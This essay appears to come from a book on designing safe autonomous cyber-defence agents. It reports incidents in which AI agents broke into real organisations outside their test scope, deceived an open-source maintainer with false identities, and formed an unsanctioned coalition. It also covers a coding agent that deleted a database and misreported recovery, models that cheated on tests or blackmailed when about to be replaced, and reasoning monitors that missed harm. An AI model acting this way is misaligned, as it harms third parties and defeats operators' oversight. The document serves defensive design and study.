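Automatic isolation can still be justified when only 9 per cent of flags are real. There are about ten false flags for every real one, so isolating a machine on a single flag is worthwhile if leaving an attacked machine connected does more than ten times as much harm as disconnecting a clean one. An infection that can reach 199 other workstations may well do that much harm. But this comparison treats each disconnection separately, and 79 disconnections in one day do more damage than 79 spread over a year. Staff would also soon demand that somebody switch the agent off.

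A less disruptive first response avoids most of the problem. After a single flag, the agent could record the machine's traffic and limit its speed for half an hour while it looks for other evidence. It would act on its own to isolate the machine only if a second check confirmed the flag. A real attack would continue at reduced speed in the meantime.

The chance that a flag is real also depends on how common attacks are. During an outbreak in which 500 of the 10,000 events are attacks, 84 per cent of the flags are real, and immediate isolation makes more sense. But the agent should not estimate the number of attacks from its own flags, because a burst of false alarms would then make later false alarms look more credible. False alarms can also distort the agent's priorities.

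### Three organisations outside the exercise

In 2026, agents built on language models misunderstood their situation and acted against real companies. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, disclosed that the company's Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model is given a fictional scenario and must break into another machine to find a hidden piece of information. According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but they could in fact reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could search. The models ran without the misuse filters used in the public versions.

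Anthropic found the three incidents, which involved six runs, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI had reported a similar breach. Each incident involved a different model:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not solve the task on its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it eventually noted that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
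- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026.
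- An unreleased research model lost contact with its target, looked for alternatives and broke into an unrelated company's systems. When it recognised that the company was real, it stopped.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to training failures, since the models had acted on a false belief that the tests had given them. In September it withdrew much of this explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributed the models' conduct to biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task. It also reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

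### What changed the models' conduct

Anthropic tested how much the false belief mattered by restarting the models from chosen points in the incident records, changing the text they were given and tallying what they did next.

| Model | What the researchers added or changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | No clear change in its actions |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | It never used the original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated one |
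| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the scope just before the action | It stopped in 90% of runs |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% of runs |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing a business several years old | It acted on the real system in 67% of runs, against 69% without the record |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system that access was not permitted | It acted in 23% of runs, nearly always only reading |
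| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note prohibiting access | It did not act |
| Research model | Details that made the company look fictitious | It never stopped, against 5.5% of runs with the real details |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the systems were real | It always stopped |

When the researchers questioned Opus 4.7, it correctly said in 89 per cent of answers that the company was real, but wrongly said in 75 per cent that it was authorised to enter the system. It inferred this authorisation from the shared name and from being able to reach the site. When the researchers then asked who had given permission, it always conceded that it had none. In repeated runs, however, its reasoning raised the question of permission only 1.5 per cent of the time.

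Mythos 5 received evidence that it was acting on real systems, but this hardly affected its conclusion. When researchers showed each result from the incident separately to fresh copies of the model, the copies classified 79 per cent as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 per cent of its actions. The researchers also strengthened the signs that the target was real at the point where the model committed itself to publishing the package. This raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before.

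The research model took more care but still wrongly concluded that the internet was a replica. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and it reached the same conclusion in 75 per cent of repeated runs. Its decision to stop was less reassuring than it first appeared, because when the researchers restarted it from the moment it recognised the company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs.

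Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in these experiments. A restarted model continues a harmful course it has already begun. Other language models simulated many of the replies from outside systems, and language models graded most of the results. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage. Anthropic is also judging its own products, and has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

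Training may be one cause. Many of the environments in which models practise are simulations, so a model that is unsure may lean towards concluding that it is in one. The office agent could acquire the same habit if its designers trained it mainly on invented infections.

### 122 runs with the internet open on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different kind of failure in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. The internet connection was deliberate here, because AISI wanted to measure what the models could do under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters.

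Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long line of activity by one agent, so they were not 19 separate decisions.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented people to support the change and put pressure on a maintainer, who rejected the change. Agents also sent harmful files to real people, tried prompt injection against other AI systems, and left messages and accounts that later agents used. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

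In a number of runs, an error in the testers' prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the task within the intended scope. This explains only part of what happened, because in other runs the agent had everything it needed and still went outside the scope. No one had told the agents to keep away from real people, because AISI had not thought this instruction necessary for models whose training already covered acceptable behaviour.

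### Telling a mistake from a departure

An agent can take the same out-of-scope action by mistake or knowingly. For example, it might attack a real company because its situation model wrongly places that company inside the exercise, or it might attack even though its model correctly places the company outside. One way to tell which happened is to tell the agent that the company is outside the exercise and see whether its behaviour changes.

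By this test, Opus 4.7 made a mistake about permission, because a clear prohibition stopped it. The mistake was careless, since the model hardly ever checked. Mythos 5 is harder to classify. It acted on a plain statement that the host was real, which suggests a mistake, but it ignored weaker evidence, which fresh copies of the same model could interpret correctly. It may have responded only to very strong evidence.

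The evidence from AISI is also mixed. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), a software developer's commentary, reproduces parts of AISI's technical report. The agent had apparently misunderstood its situation, mistaking the open-source project for part of its task. But after somebody warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used a second false identity to vouch for the code, timing that message to look independent. This was deliberate deception, but it does not prove that the agent believed its readers were real people, because the same trick would make sense against simulated ones. AISI says it cannot yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

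Outside experts emphasise different aspects of the incidents. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute stresses the human decisions behind them: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems, points out that agents from several developers repeatedly took unauthorised routes, and he thinks the tendency may be hard to remove. Ciaran Martin, founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says the incidents had different causes and the common failure was a lack of monitoring.

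Better information helps an agent whose actions depend on what it observes. If its observations make little difference to what it does, only a limit enforced outside the agent will help. The designer of a command channel needs to allow for both cases.

### Known platforms and enforced boundaries

In the office, Tyugu's restriction to known platforms could mean that the agent may isolate a machine only if a technician has registered it, its wiring and its normal traffic. The agent could observe an unregistered laptop but would have to leave any action to the operator. Somebody would have to keep the register up to date, and the defence would be weakest against an attacker using an unregistered machine.

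The restriction must also actually be in place. Anthropic and Irregular both thought the test environment was closed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) therefore asks evaluators to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that each task has a solution. An impossible task gives an agent a reason to search elsewhere. In the office example, the equivalent check would be to compare the wiring table with the switch every morning, before the agent is allowed to close any ports.

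An enforced boundary is a limit that a program or device outside the agent applies regardless of what the agent believes. Anthropic now recommends that cyber evaluations have no internet access by default and that their only outside connection be to the model itself. With such a boundary, it would not have mattered whether Mythos 5 believed the internet was real. But any boundary can fail, and in July OpenAI's models left a closed environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

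A boundary reduces realism and usefulness. AISI had opened the connection partly so that agents could download tools, and it now plans finer controls that would allow some traffic and block the rest. Someone must decide in advance what the agent will legitimately need, and anything they leave out blocks useful work.

The boundary can also rely on wrong information. Suppose the office's switch refuses any order to close port 3 because the payroll machine is connected there. If the technician moves that machine to port 12, the switch still protects port 3, which is now empty, and lets the agent cut off the payroll machine. The rule should name the machine by an identifier that the switch reads directly from the equipment.

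### Independent sensors

A second source of evidence is most valuable when it fails for different reasons from the first. In the false-alarm calculation, suppose the agent isolates a machine only if a second detector with the same error rates also flags the event. If the detectors make their errors independently, both flag an average of 9.8 of the 10 attacks and only one harmless event. About 91 per cent of the events that both flag are then real attacks, up from 9 per cent with one detector, but the share of missed attacks rises from 1 to 2 per cent.

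If the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms, perhaps because both use the same list of suspicious addresses, about 50 remain. Only 16 per cent of the flags raised by both detectors are then real, so the office gains little from buying the second one.

Combining a scanner on the workstation with a traffic record on the switch is better than using two scanners, because malicious software can falsify a scan on the machine it controls but cannot easily alter the switch's records. A drone can similarly compare GPS with inertial navigation, which calculates position from the craft's own movements. Inertial navigation drifts over time, so an attacker who shifts the GPS position slowly enough may still escape notice.

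A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can repeat the agent's mistakes about its situation. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. When the monitor could read the model's reasoning, it flagged only around 1 per cent of the actions, because the monitor also accepted the claim that the environment was simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50 per cent. In another incident, the reasoning helped, because the research model had written down that it was doing harm. A designer could therefore run the check with and without the reasoning and raise an alarm if either version finds a problem, though this costs more and produces more false alarms.

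AISI discovered its incident when its general security monitoring, an independent source not intended for this purpose, detected unusual data transfers leaving the research systems. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, but by then the activity had gone on for up to three days.

### Stating the scope so that a program can read it

If a prompt says "you have no internet access" when the agent does have access, the agent begins with a false belief and may explain away evidence against it. The instruction "do not access the internet" applies whether or not a connection exists. Anthropic now asks evaluators to phrase boundaries as instructions rather than descriptions, and to list the permitted targets, actions and network limits in every prompt.

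In the office, the scope could be a file with one line for each workstation, listing its hardware identifier, the permitted actions and the date the permission ends. A name is not enough to identify a machine, because names can be shared, as they were by the real company and the fictional one. Anything not in the file is out of scope, so the agent may not act on a machine just because it can reach it. The agent and the program that enforces the boundary should read the same file, because two copies will eventually differ.

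Such a file needs constant maintenance. If a replacement computer arrives on Monday and nobody registers it until Thursday, the agent cannot isolate it before then. The file also cannot cover every circumstance. It can permit the agent to limit workstation 3, but it is hard to record in it that doing so is unwise on the night of the payroll run.

The scope must also be in the agent's recent context when it acts. A reminder stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of runs when it came immediately before the action, but in only 40 per cent when three turns separated them. The program around the model could repeat the relevant line of the file before each action. Even then, the agent would continue in one run in ten, so the statement cannot replace the enforced boundary.

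### Stopping to ask

The last remedy is for the agent to stop and ask when its observations contradict its briefing, which requires an acceptable way to stop. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run and allowed the model to end the task if the environment had failed, it gave up in every run within four turns of finding its target gone. When the replay started later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40 per cent of runs. It is better to give the agent this option early, before it has found an explanation that lets it continue.

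The fourth incident shows what can happen when the exit does not work. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented this. The model tried to abandon it seven more times during the run, and also went on to break into an outside organisation's system.

The designer should not rely on the agent to notice every contradiction, because an agent that explains away evidence will miss them. A separate program can check the facts in the briefing. For the office, it might check that the network has 200 registered workstations, that payroll is on the expected port, and that the agent has no route to the internet. If a check fails, the program blocks new actions and calls the operator.

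The checks will sometimes fail for harmless reasons. With 20 independent checks, each of which gives a false alarm on one day in a hundred, the agent would stop unnecessarily on about 18 per cent of days. An attacker could also make a check fail on purpose, for instance by connecting an extra machine, to keep the agent waiting while an infection spreads. The office can limit the disruption by blocking only the actions that depend on the failed check. The agent would then stop isolating workstations if the wiring table had an error, but not if a printer was missing.

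### The price of restriction

One objection to all these remedies is that they defeat the purpose of autonomy. An agent is useful because it can deal with what nobody foresaw. A designer who limits it to known machines and listed actions, and makes it ask frequent questions, may end up with an expensive system that does little more than a switch panel. The objection is strongest where nobody can know the surroundings in advance. An agent on a military vehicle cannot ask questions while its communications are jammed, and the enemy will use unregistered equipment. If the agent is confined to known conditions, the crew could have to do without it when they need it most.

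It is weaker in the office, where the surroundings are 200 machines that the company owns. An agent limited in where it may act can still choose which machine to examine, what evidence to collect and whether to slow a connection or cut it. It loses only the freedom to act on unlisted systems, which it rarely has a legitimate reason to do.

Better models could make some restrictions unnecessary. In a simulated version of the capture-the-flag test, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The figures therefore do not show how often these models would harm real systems, but they give no reason to rely on the model's judgement alone.

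The office could give the agent more freedom as the quality of its information improves. The agent may only observe an unregistered machine. Once a technician has registered the machine and recorded its normal traffic, the agent may slow its connection after a single flag and isolate it when two independent sources agree. If the wiring check fails, the agent may not isolate machines until somebody has corrected the table. An infection may spread further during that time, which the office would have to accept to avoid cutting off the wrong machine.

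## Limiting unexpected behaviour that comes from the agent's internal state

An agent with a clear command and a correct situation model can still put the wrong task first. Tyugu called this danger "unexpected emotions" and sketched a way to keep many priorities manageable.

### Twenty priorities in four groups

In a chapter of NATO CCD COE's *2012 4th International Conference on Cyber Conflict* (2012), Tyugu sketches an agent with priorities p1, p2, ..., pn, which control how it selects goals, reacts immediately to events and interprets its inputs. Many priorities depend on the agent's state in a similar way, so the designer sorts them into a much smaller number of groups, e1, e2, ..., ek. For each group ei, a function fi takes the agent's state s and sets all the priorities in the group. Tyugu compares each function to an emotion, since fear in a person also changes many reactions at once.

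Suppose the office agent has 20 priorities in four groups of five:

| Group | Two of its five priorities | What its function reads |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Isolate infected machines; keep isolated machines cut off | Alerts in the last ten minutes |
| Investigation | Scan flagged machines; record unusual traffic | Alerts that nobody has examined |
| Service | Release clean machines; lift old speed limits | Staff without a working connection |
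| Reporting | Answer the operator; announce disconnections | Minutes since the last report |

If each priority can be low, normal or high, 20 priorities have 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. A reviewer who looked at one per second would need 110 years. If the priorities are instead grouped under four functions, and each function has three settings that each fix all five of its priorities, there are only 3⁴ = 81 combinations. A reviewer could check them all in less than seven hours at five minutes each.

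The 81 combinations cover everything the functions can produce, but the designer must also check that the functions produce the right combination for each state. If the state consists of six readings with ten possible values each, there are a million states, and a program can run them all through four short functions in seconds. Someone still has to specify which results are wrong, for example any state in which reporting is low while the agent is disconnecting machines.

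The drawback of grouping actions is that one wrong function gives a whole group the wrong priority. Suppose a faulty scanner update flags a harmless file on 60 workstations. The containment function depends only on the number of alerts, so its value jumps to high. The agent isolates the flagged machines, then the machines that exchanged data with them, and keeps all of them cut off. With 20 separate priorities, an error in one would have affected only one kind of action.

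The designer can make the function less vulnerable to false input by having it read two independent sources, such as the scanner and the switch. Some duties, such as STOP and the reports to the operator, should stay outside the groups and come first regardless of the alerts.

Tyugu adds that groups can influence one another. In the office, a rise in containment might lower service, so the same false alarm would change ten priorities instead of five. If complaints from disconnected staff then raised service and lowered containment, the agent could release the machines, isolate them again at the next alert, and keep alternating. The reviewer would still have only 81 combinations to examine, but would also have to examine the order in which they can follow one another. Tyugu did not test the model.

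### The state of a language-model agent

An agent built on a language model has no such table. Its next action depends on the model's input text and on tendencies the model acquired in training.

The agent's internal state includes the space left in its context window, the wording of its goal and its learned dispositions. The context window is the limited amount of text the model can read at once, measured in tokens (words or parts of words), and a long task fills it. The wording of the goal can change during the task, because after six hours the version in the text may be a summary of a summary. Learned dispositions include tendencies such as finishing a task whatever gets in the way. An operator with access to the agent's records can read the text and measure the remaining space, but usually has to infer the dispositions from behaviour.

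### How limits disappear over a long task

When the text has nearly filled the context window, the harness usually has a model summarise it and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. Zhong and colleagues traced some cases of file misuse to compaction, and later experiments measured how often it removes a restriction on the agent.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but to delete nothing until the user approved. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. The researchers then let it continue from the summary, with a message that told it to carry on but did not approve any deletions. It deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

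The summary had kept the limit in only 25 sessions. Losing the limit made a violation much more likely. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions that had lost it (37 per cent), compared with 2 of the 25 that had kept it (8 per cent).

In a larger test of several summarising methods, the summaries kept an average of 17 per cent of the limits. Most of the models were small or medium-sized, and the researchers built many of the long sessions by joining shorter ones. They also tested 126 naturally occurring limits from software problem reports, and no method kept more than 28.6 per cent of them. Emphasising or repeating a limit helped somewhat.

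Larger models also lose limits during compaction. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to rebuild a program from its behaviour. The instructions told the models not to copy the original, not to use the internet, and to write an original implementation. On average, about one of these three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The figures come from only two programs, and models differed considerably.

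Compacting earlier and more often hardly affected task scores for the two models with the largest context windows. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can reread its files to see what it has built, but the rules existed only in the text that the harness had discarded. In records of real users' sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A test that measures only finished work would therefore not detect that these instructions had been lost.

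The office agent has the same weakness. If a summary omits that workstations 17, 42 and 96 are isolated, the agent can find this out from the network switch. But if the summary omits the rule that it must never isolate the payroll machine, the agent can't recover that rule from anything on the network.

A limit can also lose its effect while it is still in the text. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes deletion, in which compaction removes a limit, from dilution, in which a growing text weakens the model's attention to the limit. The paper deals with deletion, while *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) measured dilution.

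Gamage gave 12 models a simulated fault to investigate and eight rules about the form of their answers. In the best-documented case, Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73 per cent of runs at turn 5 and 33 per cent at turn 16, but it included a required incident number every time. An auditor who checked only for the number would have thought the model was still following its rules.

The researcher used formatting rules because a program can check them reliably, but nobody has shown that security rules fade at the same rate. One model, Gemma 4 31B, broke hardly any rules at any length. Failures increased with the amount of text and had little to do with the number of turns. Much of the text described 20 additional tools, so designers have a reason to leave out tools the agent doesn't need.

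*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found a different pattern within single answers. Models almost always obeyed rules such as "never use a comma", but often forgot actions they were supposed to take at the end. The paper suggests that this is because a prohibition applies to every word, while a final action is due long after the instruction. Gamage's results may differ because they come from long conversations rather than single answers. The office can't assume that an agent will follow either kind of instruction. The agent may stop obeying "Never isolate workstation 3" during the night, and it may forget "call the technician at 07:00".

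Stored memories cause a related problem. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests of memory systems that shorten an agent's notes. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, the shortened notes kept a claim but dropped the source's limits on how it could be used. For example, a technician's note that workstation 17 may go back on the network after a second scan could lose the condition about the scan.

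### Patterns that resemble emotions

Tyugu expected that agents might one day have a mechanism comparable to emotions for controlling their priorities. Researchers at Anthropic have since looked for something similar inside a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write short stories about characters who experienced one of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's internal activity on the stories for each emotion, then subtracted the average across all emotions to get a characteristic pattern, or vector, for each one.

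The patterns also appeared in texts that did not name an emotion. When a user claimed to have taken a painkiller, the pattern for "afraid" grew stronger as the stated dose rose from safe to life-threatening.

The researchers tested whether the patterns affect behaviour or merely accompany it by artificially adding them to the model's activity, which is known as steering. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes two such tests. In one, the model had to write programs under requirements it could not meet honestly. The pattern for "desperate" strengthened after each failure, peaked when the model considered a way to cheat, and subsided once the cheat passed the checks. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating, and steering towards "calm" reduced it.

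In the other test, the model played an email assistant that learnt that it was about to be replaced and that the manager responsible was having an affair. Without steering, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of runs. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate, and steering towards "calm" lowered it. The released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

As in Tyugu's model, a single internal quantity changed several kinds of behaviour. But no designer chose which behaviours were grouped together, and the effects are not always regular. Moderate steering towards "anger" increased blackmail, whereas strong steering led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. A designer therefore cannot assume that turning such a pattern down will make the agent behave better.

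Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything. They also found no evidence of a lasting emotional state in its internal activity. The patterns in that activity mostly reflect what matters for the passage the model is reading or about to write, though the model can look back at earlier passages.

The pattern for "desperate" also became active when the model detected during a long programming session that it was using up its token budget. The office's designers could therefore reserve enough tokens for a final report and let the agent report that a task is impossible. These are sensible precautions, but the steering experiments did not test them. Anthropic suggests monitoring the patterns as an early warning. This requires access to the model's internal activity, which an office that rents a model over the internet will not normally have. Reading what the model writes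 is not a substitute, because steering towards "desperate" sometimes increased cheating while the written reasoning still looked calm and methodical.

### When an agent says that it panicked

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with the coding agent from Replit, an online programming platform. The agent deleted his live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes. When asked why, it wrote that it had panicked.

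The agent's statement that it panicked does not confirm Tyugu's comparison of wrong priorities to panic, because the statement is a generated explanation. A language model that has to explain a disastrous mistake will produce a plausible account, and people often say that they panicked. Nobody had measured the model's internal activity at the time of the deletion. The agent had also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data.

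Replit's agent was able to delete live data during a ban on changes. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones. This helps whether the agent lost the instruction, misjudged the situation or ranked its tasks badly, so a designer can apply the lesson without knowing the cause.

A year later, in July 2026, OpenAI described a long-running model that had posted publicly against its instructions. This kind of breach can happen because the instruction is no longer in the text the model is reading, or because the model still has the instruction but prioritises the task over it. To determine which happened, an investigator needs a record of the exact text the model was reading before it acted, because asking the agent afterwards is much less reliable. The office should therefore save that text whenever an agent is disconnected.

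### Gateways that all slow down together

Kott and colleagues describe a group of agents that causes harm even though each agent behaves sensibly. In their example, the agents are gateways, devices that pass traffic between networks. Each gateway learns to reduce its performance when traffic from one source suddenly increases, which is a reasonable defence against an attack. But in an emergency, a headquarters may send far more messages than usual, causing all the gateways to slow down when people need them most.

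Suppose ten gateways can each carry 100 messages per second, and an emergency requires 800. If every gateway halves its capacity, the group carries only 500. If only four halve theirs, the group carries 6 × 100 + 4 × 50 = 800, which is just enough.

Kott and colleagues propose varying the agents' logic for this reason, and observe that people avoid some such failures because they do not all reason alike. But designers then have to check several kinds of behaviour instead of one. The workshop report also warns, without giving measurements, that groups of agents that work well when resources are ample may reorganise under stress and fail badly. Trials on a quiet network would not reveal such failures.

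### Commands that pass through several agents

In many systems, one agent receives a command and passes parts of it to others. If each handoff has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the command intact, and errors are independent, the command has a 77 per cent chance (0.95⁵) of remaining intact after five handoffs. Raising that to 95 per cent would require each handoff to be about 99 per cent reliable.

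The figure of 0.95 is only an illustration, and it treats a command as a single unit. Given Salle and colleagues' findings, a task may survive more often than its limits. Suppose that the task survives each handoff with probability 0.99 and the limit with probability 0.9. After five handoffs, the task is intact in 95 per cent of cases and the limit in 59 per cent. If the two losses are independent, the last agent has the task without the limit in 39 per cent of cases, and may then efficiently carry out an order that the operator never gave.

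The office can avoid most of this by having an ordinary program attach an exact copy of the original command to every handoff. Each agent can add its own explanation, but the last agent reads the operator's original fields rather than a fifth retelling. The last agent can still misunderstand those fields, but the earlier agents' errors no longer accumulate.

The working history needs more caution. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that all the agents it tested moved further from their original goal in long, demanding tasks and under pressure from competing goals. Newer agents drift less. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents told to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund mostly kept to this goal under pressure. But when they took over the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted the same way. How well a model ranked its instructions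 in general poorly predicted whether it would resist this inherited drift. An agent that takes over a task in the office should therefore start from the order and fresh readings from the network, and consult its predecessor's history only where necessary.

### Coalitions nobody ordered

A real case now bears on Tyugu's fear of unwanted coalitions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

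This matches much of Tyugu's prediction. The agents cooperated without orders, on a channel that their controllers had not provided, and against an organisation that had nothing to do with the test. More than half of them took part, so the behaviour was not limited to one faulty agent.

METR concluded that the agents' main motive in the incident seemed to be finding out how the evaluation's scoring worked, which is closely tied to the task they had received. The incident therefore does not match his most alarming scenario, in which agents start a conflict to pursue their own desires. A coalition can evidently form around an ordinary task, and designers who look only for agents with hostile aims would miss such a coalition.

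It is also hard to say how much the communication contributed, because agents with the same task and similar training might have chosen the same target independently, as the gateways choose the same response without communicating. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare similar groups with and without a shared channel, in a properly closed environment.

### Comparing the remedies

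The table shows what each of the five remedies available to the office would do on the night when the scanner wrongly flags 60 workstations.

| Remedy | What it contributes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of priorities | Reports keep their place ahead of isolations | The agent works through all 60 machines |
| Cap of six isolations per hour | At most six people lose their connection in the first hour | In a real outbreak, infected machines stay connected |
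| Limits stored outside the agent's memory and restated | The agent is reminded not to isolate payroll | The model breaks a limit that it has just read |
| Goals that expire | The order to contain the infection ends at 07:00 | The agent does the damage before 07:00 |
| Observable channels between agents | The operator sees the false alarm spread from one agent to another | The agents make the same mistake in full view |

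Storing and restating limits has the best experimental support. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, copy every limit into a separate register and add the register to each summary. The model captured over 90 per cent of the limits. In a test where the agent chose between a permitted and a forbidden response, the share of correct choices rose from about 54 per cent, little better than guessing, to 93 to 96 per cent. The office does not need this extra model, because its orders already contain the limits in fixed fields, which a program can copy without error.

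How and when the program restates a limit also matters. Gamage reports that repeating the rules before the model starts breaking them restores obedience, but the right moment varies by model. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), a report by developers, describes short reminders that the harness sends when a particular problem occurs. Models followed these reminders noticeably more often when they were sent as user messages than as additional system instructions. The report attributes this to system messages having less influence on the model as a session gets longer. Reminders must repeat existing instructions and not add new ones, because otherwise the reminder system would be giving the agent its own orders, as a second operator would.

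Restating a limit does not always prevent violations, however. In the email experiment, repeating the limit after compaction reduced the sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13 in 100. If the office cannot accept a mistake, a program outside the agent must block the action as well. The register also needs a way to cancel entries. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that when facts changed, memories that only grew did worse than no memory, while withdrawing contradicted entries preserved accuracy. It also reports that labelling each memory with how much authority it carried ended the unauthorised actions that had followed from lost limits. In the office, such a label could show that a note about releasing workstation 17 came from a file and not from the operator.

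The evidence for giving agents fewer persistent goals is more indirect. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) gave agents three maintenance tasks that were impossible under the documented rules. When the harness pressed the agents to keep going until they had finished, the share of runs with violations rose from 38.9 to 68.8 per cent across three models. The experiment varied this pressure, not the number or duration of the agents' goals, but it still supports giving each goal an end and accepting "impossible within the rules" as a proper result.

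Developers encourage persistence because it improves performance on long tasks. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* attributes two incidents that OpenAI reported in 2026 to an impossible goal combined with a long, persistent effort. It also cites Anthropic figures showing that new users let the agent act without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 per cent. The agents that run longest may therefore have the least supervision. A good design makes goals expire unless the operator renews them, but keeps limits in force until the operator withdraws them.

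The case for capping an agent's actions rests on arithmetic and engineering judgement. Kott and colleagues list resource limits among the possible restrictions on an agent but do not measure their effect. An hourly cap gives people more time to intervene but does not limit the total number of actions. At six isolations per hour, a mistaken agent could still disconnect 84 machines between 17:00 and 07:00, so the office also needs a maximum for the night. If several agents can isolate machines, they must share one counter, because ten agents with a cap of six each could disconnect 60 machines in an hour.

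The case for a fixed order of priorities also rests on reasoning. A fixed order is easy to inspect, and a false alarm cannot change it. But if isolating machines always takes priority over releasing them, a steady stream of alerts means that nobody ever gets a clean machine back. To prevent this, the designer can reserve one action in five for the task that has waited longest. If the agent is a language model, an ordinary program should also keep the queue and give the model one task at a time, because priorities in the prompt can fade or be deleted like any other instruction. The model can still put a false alarm in the wrong category, so the fixed order protects the office from only part of the problem.

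The Hugging Face incident is a strong reason for using observable channels, although it does not show that observation would have prevented the attack. Agents should be able to exchange messages only through a channel that records them, and the network should block every other route. A person would need 194 hours to read 70,000 messages at ten seconds each, so a program has to do most of the monitoring. It could alert the operator when many agents turn to the same target, or when one agent asks another to do something outside its scope. Fixed-format messages are much easier to monitor, because agents writing free prose can agree on a plan in words that no filter was built to detect.

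## Planning for lost contact and for stopping the agent

An operator can correct the agent's mistakes only while commands get through, so the designers must decide in advance what the agent does when contact is lost. They must also make sure that STOP still works if the rest of the agent fails.

### Five responses to silence

Suppose the office's operator works from home, and the line to the office fails at 23:10. Workstations 17, 42 and 96 are isolated and the payroll run is half finished. The agent can respond in five ways.

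| Response | In the office | When it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Keep all permissions | Delay does more harm than a mistake, and mistakes stay local | Nobody corrects a mistake |
| Hold | Start nothing new and leave the ports as they are | The system can manage without the agent for a while | An infection spreads unopposed |
| Narrow the permissions | Slow suspicious machines but isolate none | Some useful actions are easy to undo | The remaining actions are too weak against a real attack |
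| Return | Restore the port settings from before the incident | A known position or configuration is still safe | The old settings reconnect infected machines |
| Shut down | End the agent's program | An uncontrolled agent is worse than none | Anyone who can cut the line can remove the agent |

Narrower permissions are the best first response for the office. Slowing a clean machine for half an hour does little damage, while holding would leave the network undefended. Returning makes more sense for an aircraft, which cannot simply stop where it is.

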